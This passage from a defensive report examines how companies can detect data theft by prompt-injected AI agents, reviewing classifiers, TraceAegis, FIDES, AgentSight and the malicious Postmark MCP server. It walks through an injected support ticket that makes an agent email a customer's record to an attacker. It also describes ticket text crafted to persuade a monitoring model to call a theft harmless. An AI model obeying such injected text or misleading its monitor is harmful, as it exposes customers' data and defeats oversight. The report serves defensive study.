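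| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

Reading the content of the tool calls makes the biggest difference, adding at least 25 percentage points. This holds whether the score of 0.640 belongs to GAT, as one table in the paper reports, or to GraphSAGE, as another does. The links add very little, since a network that ignores them does about as well as those that use them.

The two best classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many simple decision trees. They receive only the average and maximum of each embedding value across the session's calls, and these don't record the order of the calls. Reading a file and then sending an email therefore produces the same input as doing the two in reverse. On this benchmark, at least, attacks are easier to recognise from the text of the calls than from their order.

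A detector with an AUROC of 0.975 would still raise far too many false alarms for the mail-order company. XGBoost flagged 7.1% of benign sessions, which would mean about 355 false alarms a day at 5,000 tickets a day. If one run in 100,000 is hijacked, about one alarm in 7,700 would be real. In RAS-Eval, where attacked sessions outnumber benign ones by about six to one, the same error rates give a precision of about 99%.

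### Why random splits raised the scores

Researchers usually divide their data into training and test sets at random. When Zavrak did this, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with the same network and training method. RAS-Eval has about 55 sessions per task, so after a random split nearly every task in the test set also appears in the training set.

Different tasks use different tools, so the metadata reveals which task a session belongs to. If most of a task's training sessions were attacked, a classifier can label any session with that combination of tools as attacked and often be right, without having learned anything about attacks. The hash may also have helped identify the task, because hashes match only when the arguments are identical, which can easily happen when two sessions carry out the same task.

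In task-disjoint testing, all sessions of a task go into either the training set or the test set, so memorising tasks doesn't help the detector. Content scores also fell in this test, from 0.992 to 0.891 for GAT, but much less than the metadata score. Memorisation may also have raised the scores that Li and colleagues reported for encrypted traffic.

The task-disjoint results are more trustworthy but less precise. Zavrak tested on three different selections of only 16 of the 80 tasks each, and the metadata score varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

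The support agent handles the same few kinds of ticket every day, so a detector that has memorised those tasks might be quite useful there. But the company would first need examples of attacks on them, and few companies have any. Zavrak also tried training a network on benign sessions first and then refining it with labelled examples. With the full set of labelled examples, this did no better than training on them alone, and with fewer it was usually worse.

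### Recognising the attack or the model

All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval come from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the benign sessions come from eight. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise glm-4-flash's writing style rather than attacks.

Zavrak checked for this, but only in the metadata. He trained a classifier to pick out the glm-4-flash sessions among the benign ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. The metadata evidently doesn't identify the model. But the high scores depend on the content, and Zavrak acknowledges that the embeddings might reveal the model's style. He says the dataset has too few benign sessions from glm-4-flash to run a test on that model alone. He could still have repeated his check using the embeddings of the same benign sessions, but he doesn't report doing so.

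Indirect evidence suggests that the classifiers learned more than style. In one of the three selections, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, 82% that altered only responses, and 37% that altered only arguments. Since glm-4-flash ran all of these attacks, a classifier that merely recognised the model should have caught the three kinds about equally often. The evidence is limited because the arguments-only group had just 57 sessions and Zavrak gives no breakdown for XGBoost.

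The 37% is also discouraging for detecting theft, because an attacker may need to change only one argument to make an agent open a different file or look up a different customer. Zavrak explains that such a change barely moves the embedding, which may stay within the normal range. Falsified responses, by contrast, would do little to help a thief copy records unnoticed.

Results were considerably weaker on a second benchmark, ATBench, which has 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions, more than 2,000 tools, and attacks that include prompt injection. The best classifier, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 21% of the benign sessions, even though the sessions were split randomly into training and test sets, without separating them by task. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. A company with many different agents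 should probably expect an AUROC closer to 0.784 than to the earlier 0.975.

Another limit is that Zavrak's detector evaluates a session only after its last call, so in his example the email has already been sent. He intends it for audits and investigations, and notes that evaluating each call as it happens would require a rule for deciding on partial evidence. The support agent's runs take a few seconds, so a result after the session would still come soon enough to limit further thefts if somebody acted on it.

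### Learning one agent's normal sequence

If the order of calls contributed little in Zavrak's test, this may be because his classifiers had to cover many unrelated tasks. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, took the opposite approach and learned the normal behaviour of one agent at a time. Their system, TraceAegis, learns from past benign runs and needs no examples of attacks. One of their test agents advises patients on which hospital department to visit, and the method works on it as follows:

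1. A gateway log supplies the tools that the agent called, their order, and their inputs and outputs. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.
2. The system sorts the tools into levels by the order in which earlier runs used them. The list of accepted symptoms comes first and the recommendation of departments second. The checklists of the 18 departments share the third level, because the agent may fetch them in any order.
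3. The system splits each run into units. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological problems, one unit ends with orthopaedics and the other with psychiatry.
4. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges similar ones, for example into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
5. For a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether it has seen the units before, and raises an alarm if it hasn't. If the units are familiar, a language model compares the run's content with the rules. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to the ear, nose and throat department would trigger an alarm at this stage.

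The second test agent submits purchase requests in a simulated car company. For each agent, Liu and colleagues produced 1,300 benign runs, 150 with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and 150 with a familiar sequence but the wrong content. In some of the unfamiliar sequences, the agent searched the disk for sensitive files. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the hospital agent's 300 abnormal runs and 280 of the purchasing agent's 300. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge the runs without TraceAegis, it caught 233 and 227.

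Judging by the published scores, the tests included about 300 benign runs for each agent, and TraceAegis flagged about 10 for one agent and 21 for the other. Those are false positive rates of about 3% and 7%, so even at the lower rate the mail-order company would get more than 160 false alarms a day.

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models Liu and colleagues tried. It caught only 64 to 130 of the familiar sequences with the wrong content, depending on the model. The order of calls is therefore a strong signal when a theft requires a call the agent doesn't normally make. When a theft uses only the agent's usual calls, detection depends on the rules and the language model that applies them.

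Those rules are fairly lenient. The checking model is instructed to accept two sets of conditions if at least one item in each has a similar meaning, and to ignore extra items that don't affect the main behaviour. Some tolerance is needed because patients describe the same complaint in different words. But if an injected instruction made the support agent add a second recipient to a reply, the checking model might well treat the address as an extra item. Looking up the wrong customer could also pass if the learned rule requires only that an order number lead to a customer record.

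Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities in a technology company. Testers altered the agent's usual sequence, for instance by making it write its report before verifying the results. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered runs (94%). It also helped to identify 14 malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. This is useful evidence from outside a simulation, but the paper doesn't report the number of false alarms in this test, so readers can't calculate the precision.

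Zavrak objects that TraceAegis needs templates for each scenario. A new agent has no history to learn levels and rules from, and someone has to fill in the scenario and its vocabulary in the language model's prompts. This is a reasonable amount of work for a company with one support agent that does the same job every day. A coding agent that uses its tools in almost any order is harder to cover, because most of its tools would probably end up on the same level, leaving little order to check. TraceAegis also keeps every relation between tools it learns, so if the history contained an unnoticed theft, that theft's sequence would become part of the normal pattern.

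### A detector that never recognised a benign run

TraceAegis gives general language models rules to apply. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, instead further trained an eight-billion-parameter security model specifically for the task. The model takes traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording the steps of a program. Its 80,851 additional training examples included 35,026 synthetic traces that Claude generated.

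The training improved the model's score on 70 multiple-choice questions about security from 43% to 74%. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces, half of them benign, and asked it to call each one benign, suspicious or malicious:

| | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 benign traces | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 malicious traces | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The false positive rate of 66.7% counts only the 10 benign traces that the model called malicious. This understates the false alarms, since an analyst would also have to review the traces labeled suspicious, and the model labeled none benign. It applied the malicious label slightly more often to benign traces than to malicious ones. Treating the three labels as scores gives an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. With 15 traces of each kind, that difference is not meaningful, but there is no sign that the model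 could tell benign traces from malicious ones.

One benign workflow queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model called this data exfiltration. When an agent read a file of user accounts and sent it to attacker.com, the model called this only suspicious. Both sequences have much the same form as Zavrak's example, in which an agent reads something and then sends it. They differ mainly in whether the recipient is entitled to the data, which can't be determined from a list of tool names.

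Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was about 90% focused on attacks. He thinks the model learned that any series of several steps is a threat. His own list of sources doesn't fit that estimate, since almost a quarter of the examples are about helpfulness and factual accuracy. Those examples weren't agent workflows, however, so the model may still have seen very few benign workflows. He also tried a longer prompt that explained that most business workflows are harmless and included an example of one, but the results were exactly the same. He proposes retraining with equal numbers of benign and malicious traces, and meanwhile recommends the model only for monitoring with human review.

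His result doesn't refute those of Zavrak or Liu and colleagues, who used other methods and far more test runs. But it does show that a good score on security questions is weak evidence that a model can judge real work. All three experiments also depend on the assumption that the attack changes something in the recorded calls.

### The server that copied every email

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported an attack that almost certainly changed nothing in agents' tool calls. Companies use Postmark to send email, and its MCP server lets agents do the same. A developer unconnected with Postmark copied the server's code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public site for software packages. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company had not published its server there.

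The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every outgoing email, so the developer received a copy of each one and the recipients couldn't see the address. The Hacker News (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September, and Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. If the upload date refers to the first version, the developer built up trust and abused it within ten days.

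Nobody knows how much email he received. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. This assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total, and automated systems or developers who never used the package may have made many of them.

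Whether an agent's record would have looked normal depends on where the server added the address. Postmark documents its own server's email tool, so one can follow a message step by step:

1. The agent calls sendEmail with the recipient, the subject and the text. It may also supply a sender, a formatted version and a tag, but the tool has no BCC field.
2. A gateway between the agent and the server records this call.
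3. The MCP server turns the call into a request to Postmark. In the malicious version, the added line puts the developer's address into this request.
4. Postmark sends the email to the intended recipient and to the developer.
5. The MCP server tells the agent that it has sent the email, and repeats the message ID, the recipient and the subject. The gateway records this reply.

The theft happens in step 3, after the gateway has recorded the call, and the reply in step 5 doesn't mention it. This reconstruction uses the genuine server's documentation, so it could be wrong if the copy's replies differed. But Koi found that nothing else had changed in version 1.0.16 and writes that the agent saw only a working email tool, so the record would very probably have looked normal.

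The record of this run would match the record of the same run with the honest server, except for the message ID, which is different for every email anyway. As with the behavioural twins of Canale and Soulis, a detector that reads only this record can't tell the two runs apart, however much training data it has. Zavrak accepts that his method is weaker against attacks that don't alter observable behaviour. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another.

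A malicious server sometimes leaves evidence in the gateway's records. If it puts instructions in a tool's description, the agent has to make additional calls to carry them out, and the gateway records those calls. The same applies to instructions hidden in an email or a support ticket.

Koi says its software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, which means the software examined the server's code and not the agent's calls. Koi and The Hacker News both advised companies that had already installed the package to search their email logs, where the BCC address does appear.

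## What would have to be logged: one theft seen in five records

The Postmark theft would have shown up in the email service's log, but other thefts leave evidence elsewhere. Following one hypothetical theft through five records helps show which fields a company would need to recognise it.

### The same run with an injected instruction

Suppose the mail-order company now lets its support agent send replies through an approved online email service, using a tool called send_email that an MCP server on the same machine provides. The rest of the run is the same as before.

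In the approved run, Ms Baker asks where her order is, and the agent emails her the delivery date. In the hijacked run, an attacker who knows her order number fills in the shop's contact form under her name and email address, which the form doesn't verify. He asks the same question, then adds an instruction to send her full customer record to his own address. The agent follows the instruction, looking up the same customer and sending a single email, as in the approved run.

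The table shows what each record contains when that email is sent, with the first difference in each record in bold. The values are invented, and real products name and arrange their fields differently. The table omits times and serial numbers because they differ between any two runs.

| Record | Field | Approved run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow | Route | Agent's server to the email service, port 443 | The same |
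| | Duration | 0.4 seconds | The same |
| | Bytes sent | 2,310 | **2,694** |
| Proxy log, with decryption | Request | POST to the email service's API | The same |
| | API key | The company's | The same |
| | Request size | 1,120 bytes | **1,504 bytes** |
| EDR event | Program | MCP server, started by the support agent | The same |
| | Connection | Email service, port 443 | The same |
| Tool-call record | Agent and task | Support agent, ticket 7731 | The same |
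| | Tool | send_email | The same |
| | Recipient | baker@home.example | **orders@outsider.example** |
| | Text | The delivery date | Her address, phone number and past orders |
| Email service's audit entry | Account and sender | The company's, support@shop.example | The same |
| | Recipient | baker@home.example | **orders@outsider.example** |

The EDR events are identical. The flow record and the proxy log differ only in byte counts. The stolen record makes the reply 384 bytes longer, but ordinary replies vary by more than that, so an analyst would have to know how long this reply should have been to spot the problem. The injected text also makes the ticket download and both model calls slightly larger, but customers write tickets of all lengths. A proxy that stored the whole request would also record the recipient.

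The recipient is a much better clue, but a new address can be legitimate. People write from work, change their email provider or ask for a reply to go to their spouse. An analyst would need to know that the email contains Ms Baker's data, that the company has a different address for her, and that she didn't ask for the change. The customer look-up supplies the first two facts. The attacker wrote in her name, so no log contains the third, and somebody would have to ask her.

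The audit entry contains the recipient but not the ticket or the customer, so the analyst must first match it to the tool call, for instance by the message ID.

A rule could flag every email that sends customer data to an address not on file. With 5,000 tickets a day, if 2% of customers ask for a reply at a different address, the rule would produce 100 flags a day. With one hijacked run every 20 days, about one flag in 2,000 would be real. The rule would work better as a restriction. The email service could hold the message while the company writes to the address on file and asks for confirmation. That would inconvenience 100 customers a day, but no analyst would have to judge the cases.

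### Six things to record

For each action that sends data out, this theft and the earlier cases suggest recording:

1. Which agent acted, separately from any engineer whose account it uses.
2. For whom it acted, in this case Ms Baker.
3. On what task, so that the look-up and the email can be connected to the same ticket.
4. Where the data and the instructions came from. Here the data came from the customer database and the instruction from a public web form.
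5. Which recipient received the data and, at a shared service, which tenant. The Claude Cowork upload went to the usual host but to a stranger's tenant.
6. How much the agent has sent in total across sessions, since an attacker can steal one record per ticket for weeks.

The existing proposals cover parts of this list, and the recipient is among the weaker parts.

### The recipient is missing by default

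OpenTelemetry, the recording format that Del Rosario used, has conventions for generative AI that fix the names of fields, so that different programs describe a model call or a tool call in the same way. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a tool call, including the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the arguments and the result. The arguments and the result are opt-in, so programs record them only if somebody turns this on.

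An email's recipient is an argument, and the default settings don't log arguments. The tool-call record therefore shows that the agent used send_email but not who the email went to, so the approved and hijacked runs look the same. Even when arguments are logged, the recipient has no standard field. One tool may call it "to" and another "address", so a detector needs a separate rule for each tool.

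OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for the default. Prompts and outputs are often sensitive and large, storage costs money, and regulations may require stricter access rules for user data than for operational data. OpenTelemetry's 2026 guide, *Inside the LLM Call*, shows this choice in the coding assistant VS Code Copilot. Copilot's records contain metadata by default, such as the model's name, the duration and the number of tokens, and one setting adds the prompts, tool arguments and results.

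The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marks them as "Development", and had not officially released them by 21 August. Wang's company, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that exports such records, but he has no obvious reason to understate the conventions' maturity. A company can already use the conventions, but an alarm rule that depends on a particular field name may stop working after an update.

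*Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) proposes records designed for security staff. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It should be read as one person's proposal, not an IETF standard. Iqbal works for Zscaler, which sells web proxies, and intended the document to be informational. The December 2025 version was due to expire on 25 June 2026.

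Iqbal's common fields include the user, the agent, the session, the network addresses, and the sensitivity and volume of the data, but not the recipient or the tenant. His example of a file upload includes the destination host, which would have been the same for an approved upload as for the theft from Cowork. He does say that data access events should capture a tool's target and parameters, so an implementation could store the recipient there. But he advises against recording the content of conversations and leaves prompt injection outside the framework's scope.

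His evidence comes from 28 minutes of proxy logs at one company. Of the 525 transactions, 57 came from Cursor, an AI code editor that the company didn't manage, and Iqbal's method identified all of them. The editor had uploaded 56 KB of what appeared to be source code without triggering DLP. This is useful evidence that proxy logs can reveal an unapproved tool, but the test included no known theft and no hijacked agent. One of his clues is also weak, because loading a single web page often triggers dozens of requests, yet he considers four in the same second impossible for a person using a browser.

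### The agent, the user and the task

Both proposals have fields for the agent's identity. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines an identifier and a name for the agent, and its conventions for model calls add a conversation identifier when one is available. Iqbal's proposal has separate fields for the user and the agent, and another for how the system established their identity. But a program can log only the identities available to it. If the agent uses a company-wide API key, the email service can identify only the company.

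A token that names both the user and the agent would help. OAuth token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020, allows a token to identify a subject and an actor that works on the subject's behalf. When an engineer's coding assistant changes a file, the engineer is the subject and the assistant is the actor. If the file service logs both names, behaviour analytics can build a separate profile for each instead of one that mixes their activity. However, the service has to accept such tokens, and the standard doesn't require it to log both names.

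The support agent is harder to fit into this scheme because no person logs in to start a run. The help desk could issue a short-lived token for each ticket, with the customer as subject and the agent as actor. If the customer database limited each token to its subject's record, it would return Ms Baker's record but refuse any other customer's, even if an injected ticket made the agent request one.

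But it wouldn't stop the theft in the table. The attacker filled in the form as Ms Baker, so the help desk would issue a token in her name and the database would correctly release her record. The token doesn't limit where the agent can send the record. Putting two names in a token also doesn't stop a thief from using a copy, so the service would still need a safeguard such as DPoP.

If the agent has to ask before using a new address, the log should also record the answer. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary on OpenTelemetry's conventions, points out that the conventions have no field for a person's approval and no link between an approval and the action it authorised. An investigator might see that somebody clicked "approve" that morning but be unable to tell which email they approved.

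### Labels for where the data came from

Recording the source of each item is straightforward until the model combines several items. The reply to Ms Baker, for example, draws on the company's instructions, her ticket and her database entry. Zavrak's program connected sources to outgoing messages by looking for copied text, so it missed text that had been summarized or encoded.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, avoid comparing texts. Their system FIDES, developed at Microsoft, attaches labels to everything the agent reads and carries them over to everything the model produces from it. One label records whether the source is trusted. Another can list the people who may read the data. If the model combines items x and y, only people who were allowed to read both may read the result z:

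readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before the agent sends z to a set of recipients R, FIDES can check that each of them is on the list:

R ⊆ readers(z)

In the support run, staff and Ms Baker may read both the ticket and the customer record, so they may also read the email that the model writes. The check allows the approved email to her and stops the one to the attacker. The label doesn't depend on the wording, so the result is the same if the model summarises the record, translates it or rewrites it in Base64. If the agent had added another customer's record, only staff would be allowed to read the email, and the check would stop even a reply to Ms Baker.

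FIDES can also require that an action be chosen in a trusted context, meaning the model has read nothing from an untrusted source. A support agent that reads tickets from the public would always fail this test. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a tool send data if either the context is trusted or every recipient is allowed to read the data. Ordinary replies meet the second condition.

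FIDES can also keep the ticket away from the model that chooses the actions. It can store the ticket in a variable and let a second model, which has no tools, extract a value in a fixed format, such as an order number. The injected instruction could make the second model return the wrong number, but the instruction would never reach the model that can send email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes prompt injections in tasks such as banking, travel and office work. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks. This result is stronger than a high detection score because the check follows a fixed rule instead of estimating how suspicious an action looks, so rewording the injection doesn't change who may read the record.

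The guarantee depends on the labels, so somebody has to connect the customer database to the system in a way that gives each record the right list of readers. If an attacker first persuades another employee to replace Ms Baker's email address with his own, the check will approve his address as hers. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy, but a server like the Postmark copy could still add a recipient after the check.

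The rule also blocks harmless work. "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" inherits the restrictions of the whole customer record, although it reveals very little. According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this kind have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider this comparison partly unfair, because many undefended agents ask a person before every important action, and the benchmark does not count those interruptions. They argue that if a person may approve exceptions, researchers should count how many approvals an agent needs.

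Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the rules and takes them into account when planning, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. For example, it can ask a user once to vouch for an email containing ten tasks, instead of asking before each task. That one answer carries more risk, since the user may not notice an injected instruction among the ten. At 02:14 nobody at the mail-order company is there to answer, so a blocked reply would wait until morning.

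### Totals across sessions

A check on each email limits what an attacker can steal, but a company that only keeps records needs totals across events. Iqbal gives the example of an agent that collects customer data over three days through queries that are each harmless on their own. He proposes logging a further event that lists the earlier ones, their total volume and a combined risk. He doesn't set a threshold for that risk, and volume would be a poor measure for the support agent because each of its thefts is only a few hundred bytes.

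The company could instead count how many different customers' records each recipient has received:

N(r) = number of customers whose data went to recipient r in the past 90 days

For most genuine customers N(r) is 1, perhaps 2 or 3 if a family shares an address. An attacker who collects 600 records at one address would stand out after the first few. But if he uses a new address for each theft, N(r) never rises above 1.

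The number of emails to addresses not on file would still rise. At the assumed rate of 2%, the agent sends about 100 of these a day. Suppose the attacker adds 20 a day. If customers' requests are independent, the daily number normally varies by about √100 = 10, so 120 is high but not extraordinary. Over 30 days, the company would expect 3,000, with a variation of about √3,000 ≈ 55, but would count 3,600. The excess of 600 is about 11 times the normal variation.

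This calculation assumes that the 2% rate is stable. If the real rate rose to 2.4% because people were ordering Christmas presents for relatives, the total would also be 3,600. The company can therefore use the count to detect a change, but someone has to check a sample of the emails to find the cause, and by then the attacker may have been active for a month.

There is little evidence on how well any such total works in practice. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks building up across sessions. He classified the papers by himself and excluded most industry reports, so he may have missed such a benchmark, but the experiments by Zavrak and by Li and colleagues also judged one session or run at a time.

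### Records from outside the agent

The software that writes OpenTelemetry records often runs inside the agent's own program, so the records are unreliable if an attacker controls that program or if the agent can run commands that switch off its own logging. A malicious MCP server can also misreport what it sent.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record the agent from outside. Their program uses eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel that lets small, checked programs observe what other software does. AgentSight works as follows:

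1. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model inside the computer's encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. It therefore needs no decrypting proxy and no changes to the agent.
2. It records the programs that the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make.
3. It links a model's response to later events using the tree of processes, the time between them (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and any file name, command or web address that appears in both.
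4. It gives the linked record to a second language model, which assesses whether the actions fit the agent's task.

EDR already records much of the second step, but not the model's request that explains the action. In the hijacked support run, AgentSight could record the model's request to email orders@outsider.example, followed by the MCP server's connection to the email service. The agent couldn't keep either event out of AgentSight's record. But the connection wouldn't prove that the server used the requested recipient, and a malicious server could add another. To check the recipients, the company would also need to read the server's outgoing request.

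Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a program, and a web page it consulted contained hidden instructions. The agent sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly rated the sequence as a likely attack. The test covered a single case of data going to an unfamiliar server, and the researchers give no false positive rate. AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9% over three programming tasks, with a maximum of 4.9%.

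An agent or intruder that gained administrator rights could interfere with AgentSight too. Another individual Internet-Draft (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing agents' behavioural events. If the company keeps the signed events on a separate machine, an intruder can't alter old entries without detection. But a signature only shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, so a compromised program with a valid signing key can still sign false entries.

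Comparing two records from different sources is more useful. Each night, the company could match the gateway's tool calls with the email service's audit entries by message ID and look for two kinds of discrepancy:

- The same message has different recipients in the two records. This would have exposed the extra BCC recipient in the Postmark case.
- The email service sent a message for which the gateway has no tool call. Someone may have stolen the agent's key, or another program may be using it.

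Neither check needs a profile of normal behaviour or an example of an attack. Both would produce some false alarms, for instance if the email service automatically copies messages to an archive or the gateway loses an entry. They also miss the hijacked run in the table, because both records contain the attacker's address. The company needs the address on file to detect that theft.

Activity outside the gateway would be a serious gap without the second check, which covers some of it. A gateway doesn't record an employee's own script, and AgentSight has to run on the machine where the agent works. Neither could have recorded the thieves in the Drift case, who called Salesforce from rented computers. A company can close part of the gap by giving its agents keys that work only through the gateway, but for agents on a provider's machines, the company depends on what the provider logs.

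### Monitors that read the attacker's text

AgentSight's second model can recognise attacks that no one has written a rule for, but it has to read text that the attacker may have written. A ticket could contain one paragraph aimed at the support agent and another aimed at the monitor, claiming that the new address belongs to an approved auditor. The ShadowLeak email used a similar story about a compliance system, which worked against Deep Research. The monitor has no email tool, but such text could still cause it to classify a theft as harmless. Zheng and colleagues don't report a test with instructions aimed at the monitor.

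Restricting the monitor's answer to "safe" or "unsafe" prevents it from doing anything else, but the attacker only needs it to answer "safe". It would be safer to keep the attacker's text out of the decision where possible. An ordinary program can compare the recipient with the address on file, and nothing written in the ticket will change the result. The company could use the language model only for cases that such rules don't settle, and let it raise additional alarms but never cancel one.

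### Customers' letters in the log

A complete log of the support agent's work would contain copies of customers' letters, addresses and orders. Anyone who broke into the log could steal them without touching the agent. In the NordLayer case, a full record of the coding assistant's work would also have contained the production passwords, probably in every session. OpenTelemetry recommends that companies with sensitive data or large volumes store the content separately and put only a reference in the main log. Staff who investigate slow responses then don't need access to customers' letters.

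Storage is a smaller problem for this agent. If each of its two model calls contains 40 KB of text, 5,000 runs produce 400 MB a day, or 72 GB over the 180 days for which India's CERT-In advises keeping logs. Coding agents can produce far more, because they may resend a long conversation hundreds of times in one session. A thousand engineers who each run five sessions a day, with 200 calls of 400 KB per session, would generate 400 GB daily. Storing only the new text in each call would avoid most of that volume, but anyone reading the logs would have to reassemble the conversation.

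The company could also avoid storing most of the content. To recognise the theft in the table, it needs the ticket number, the customer whose record the agent used, and whether the recipient's address was on file. To count records per recipient, it can replace each address with a code calculated from the address and a secret key. The same address always gives the same code, but someone who steals the log without the key can't test a list of known addresses against the codes.

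Such a log would be much less sensitive, but somebody has to choose its fields before the theft. If the attacker used the right address and hid the stolen data in an attachment intended for someone else, those fields might show nothing. An investigator also couldn't tell Ms Baker exactly what the attacker had received. To make that possible, the company would have to keep the text of outgoing emails for at least a few months, under stricter access rules than the rest of the log.
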